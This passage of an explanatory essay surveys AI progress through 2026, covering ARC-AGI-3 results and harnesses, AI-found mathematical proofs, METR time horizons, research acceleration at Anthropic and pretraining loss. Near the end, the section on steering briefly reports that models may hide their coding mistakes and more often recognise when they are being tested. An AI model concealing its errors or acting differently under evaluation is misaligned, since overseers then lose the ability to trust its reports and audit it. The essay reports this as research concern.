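| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |

(The November scores on the standard setup come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.)

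The setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. The setup adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to this surrounding software, or harness.

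That objection would be serious if the harness contained someone's knowledge of the games, but OpenAI's settings mostly let the model remember its own thinking. In an earlier test, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built by hand, and it scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the tests, accepts settings that are general-purpose, available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup.

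GPT-6 Astra also took, on average, 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The median is a slightly easier baseline to beat than the original one, which was the second-best of ten players.

Few developers have matched these results. DeepSeek's best listed model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inception, the neolab that generates text by diffusion, scored 61.8% and 0.2% on the same tests. Inception has far less money than OpenAI, so its scores are weak evidence about diffusion as a method. So far, though, the gains have not come from rivals to the standard design.

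### Open problems in mathematics

A developer can train a model on puzzles that resemble a test, but that is harder with an open mathematical problem because nobody knows the answer. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled a question from the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, appeared the same month.

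In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with a colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each colour for one point and following the links. The conjecture is that if only 99% of the rules can hold, then with enough colours it is NP-hard to find a colouring that satisfies even 1% of them. (No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.) Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Her assessment counts against the suspicion that models only recombine what they have read.

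Another October result concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard methods take roughly n² steps for n numbers, and since the 1990s researchers had built other results on the assumption that no method could bring the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that this assumption is false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…* (October 2026), which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers this saves about 1% of the steps, all else being equal, so the result's value is almost entirely theoretical.

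These are among the hardest intellectual tasks anyone has set, and solving them does not suggest stagnation. The results are less useful for judging how general the models' abilities are. Mathematical problems have exact statements, and a program such as Lean can check a proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. A list of solved problems also leaves out the ones the models failed to solve.

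### Long tasks and physical tasks

METR measures how long a task a model can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. A simple curve of this kind is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is three hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 45-minute tasks and 25% of nine-hour ones. This is why horizons at 80% reliability, which forecasters also use, are much shorter.

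Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. This makes it hard to say whether progress sped up in early 2026, but even five hours would mean that the horizon had doubled about every six months since GPT-4.

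The tasks are also more self-contained and easier to check than most real work, which often depends on other people and has goals that change halfway through. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The tasks that AI can complete there are far shorter than the benchmarks imply, and the gap widened from June to October 2026. Naam still calls the abilities impressive. His evidence counts against the forecasts of very rapid progress much more than it supports the view that nothing is improving.

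Language models can also control robots to a limited extent, though their training on text hardly seems designed for it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several models by having them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. A robot that failed that often would be unacceptable to anyone hiring one, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real room. But the same model also solves grid puzzles and learns unfamiliar games. Lighthill complained in 1973 that each program worked only on the problem its makers had prepared it for, which is no longer true of the best systems.

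### Whether progress is speeding up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, to avoid relying on any single test, by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI saw no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on that kind of task, so some of the acceleration elsewhere may reflect which tasks they chose to train on.

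METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the one close look outsiders have had at a leading company's internal progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

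METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came from interviews and informal polls and are probably too high. Even if they are right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity accompanied only about a twofold gain in how fast the models improved.

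According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that withholding most of the key evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give other developers "a roadmap". Readers therefore have to trust METR about the causes. The acceleration itself is also hard to confirm from outside, because it depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

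Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention METR's further caveat that the speed-up may hold only for well-specified tasks, which a program can grade. All this matters a great deal for forecasts but less for the claim that AI lacks progress, because even at its pre-2025 rate the field would still be improving quickly.

### Prediction as a measure of ability

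OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major mathematical problems. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. The improvement compounds with each token, so a drop in loss of 0.15 makes the true text of a 100-token passage about three million times as likely in the model's estimate.

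Pachocki accepts that developers use a variety of techniques, but says these mostly draw out abilities that a model already has from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, the techniques that look like separate directions all depend on the same process. Pachocki has an interest in saying this, since OpenAI has spent most of its money on that process.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

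In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI gives a fairly similar explanation, crediting mostly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a lesser extent. Part of the curve could also be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

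Loss also misses much of what has improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes the same objection to relying on loss and publishes Anthropic's own curve, which also falls. In early December, METR researchers were still trying to explain why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while two capability indices had not. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

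### What the sceptics can still say

AI systems are less even in their abilities than people are. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked in July 2026 how a model could work on research mathematics yet score 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that most people can pick up. Two months later GPT-6 Astra had largely closed that gap, so a particular weakness is a poor basis for doubting AI in the long run. But researchers found the gap only because someone had built a new kind of test. GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and anyone who took that as a sign of general reasoning would have expected a far higher score on ARC-AGI-3. AI systems probably have other weaknesses that nobody has yet designed a test to find.

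The objection that models learn poorly from little data is stronger, although recent results complicate it. In a new game, GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer actions than the typical person, but only after an enormous amount of training. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 further on about 15 trillion tokens. If all of that were text, someone reading eight hours a day would need roughly a quarter of a million years to finish it. People also come to a new game with some preparation, including whatever evolution has built into their brains, but they have read nothing like that much text. So models now learn efficiently in some new situations, but the training that makes this possible is still extremely inefficient.

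The objection about lasting learning has held up best. A model that has mastered a game does not normally keep the skill for the next one, because its developer has fixed its weights. Notes and preserved reasoning help within a task, and GPT-6 Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much. But having a longer memory is not the same as getting better at a job over several years, and none of the high scores came from a test of that kind of improvement.

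Preparation can also raise benchmark scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 and were still useless for most tasks. Developers can practise on published ARC-AGI-3 games, and all the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize itself says a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. However, preparation is a poor explanation for the proof of a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for two decades. Sceptics would have to argue that mathematics is a special case, which is plausible but much narrower than the claim that AI lacks progress.

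### Ability without understanding

Researchers have learned to improve these systems much faster than they have learned to explain or steer them. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, the measure of a model's error in predicting text. His company could forecast that its next model would predict text better, but not that it would start proving famous conjectures.

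Steering models is no easier. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a model trained to be honest in conversations might still hide its mistakes when it writes code.

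Better models may even be harder to check. Pachocki expects that as loss falls further, the main methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise that they are being tested. Someone who defines progress as a better understanding of intelligence could therefore be disappointed by 2026. Nguyen's distinction between improving systems and understanding them fits 2026 better than it fit most earlier years.

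### Why rising scores cannot settle the question

A test can show that a system has reached some level of ability, but not how much more the same method can improve it. Pretraining loss can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so once several models score close to that, the benchmark no longer shows whether they are still improving.

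An average score can also hide a weak ability. Suppose general intelligence requires ten abilities, and a system scores 100% on nine of them and 10% on lasting learning. Its average is 91%, and only progress on lasting learning could raise it. If lasting learning turned out to need a different method, years of rising scores would not have revealed that.

It is also unclear what "the present method" is. OpenAI's models improved from 2023 to 2025 mainly through reinforcement learning and reasoning, and in 2026 through pretraining as well. Because the upward trend combines gains from several sources, it supports the claim that researchers keep finding ways to improve their systems better than the claim that any one method will be enough.
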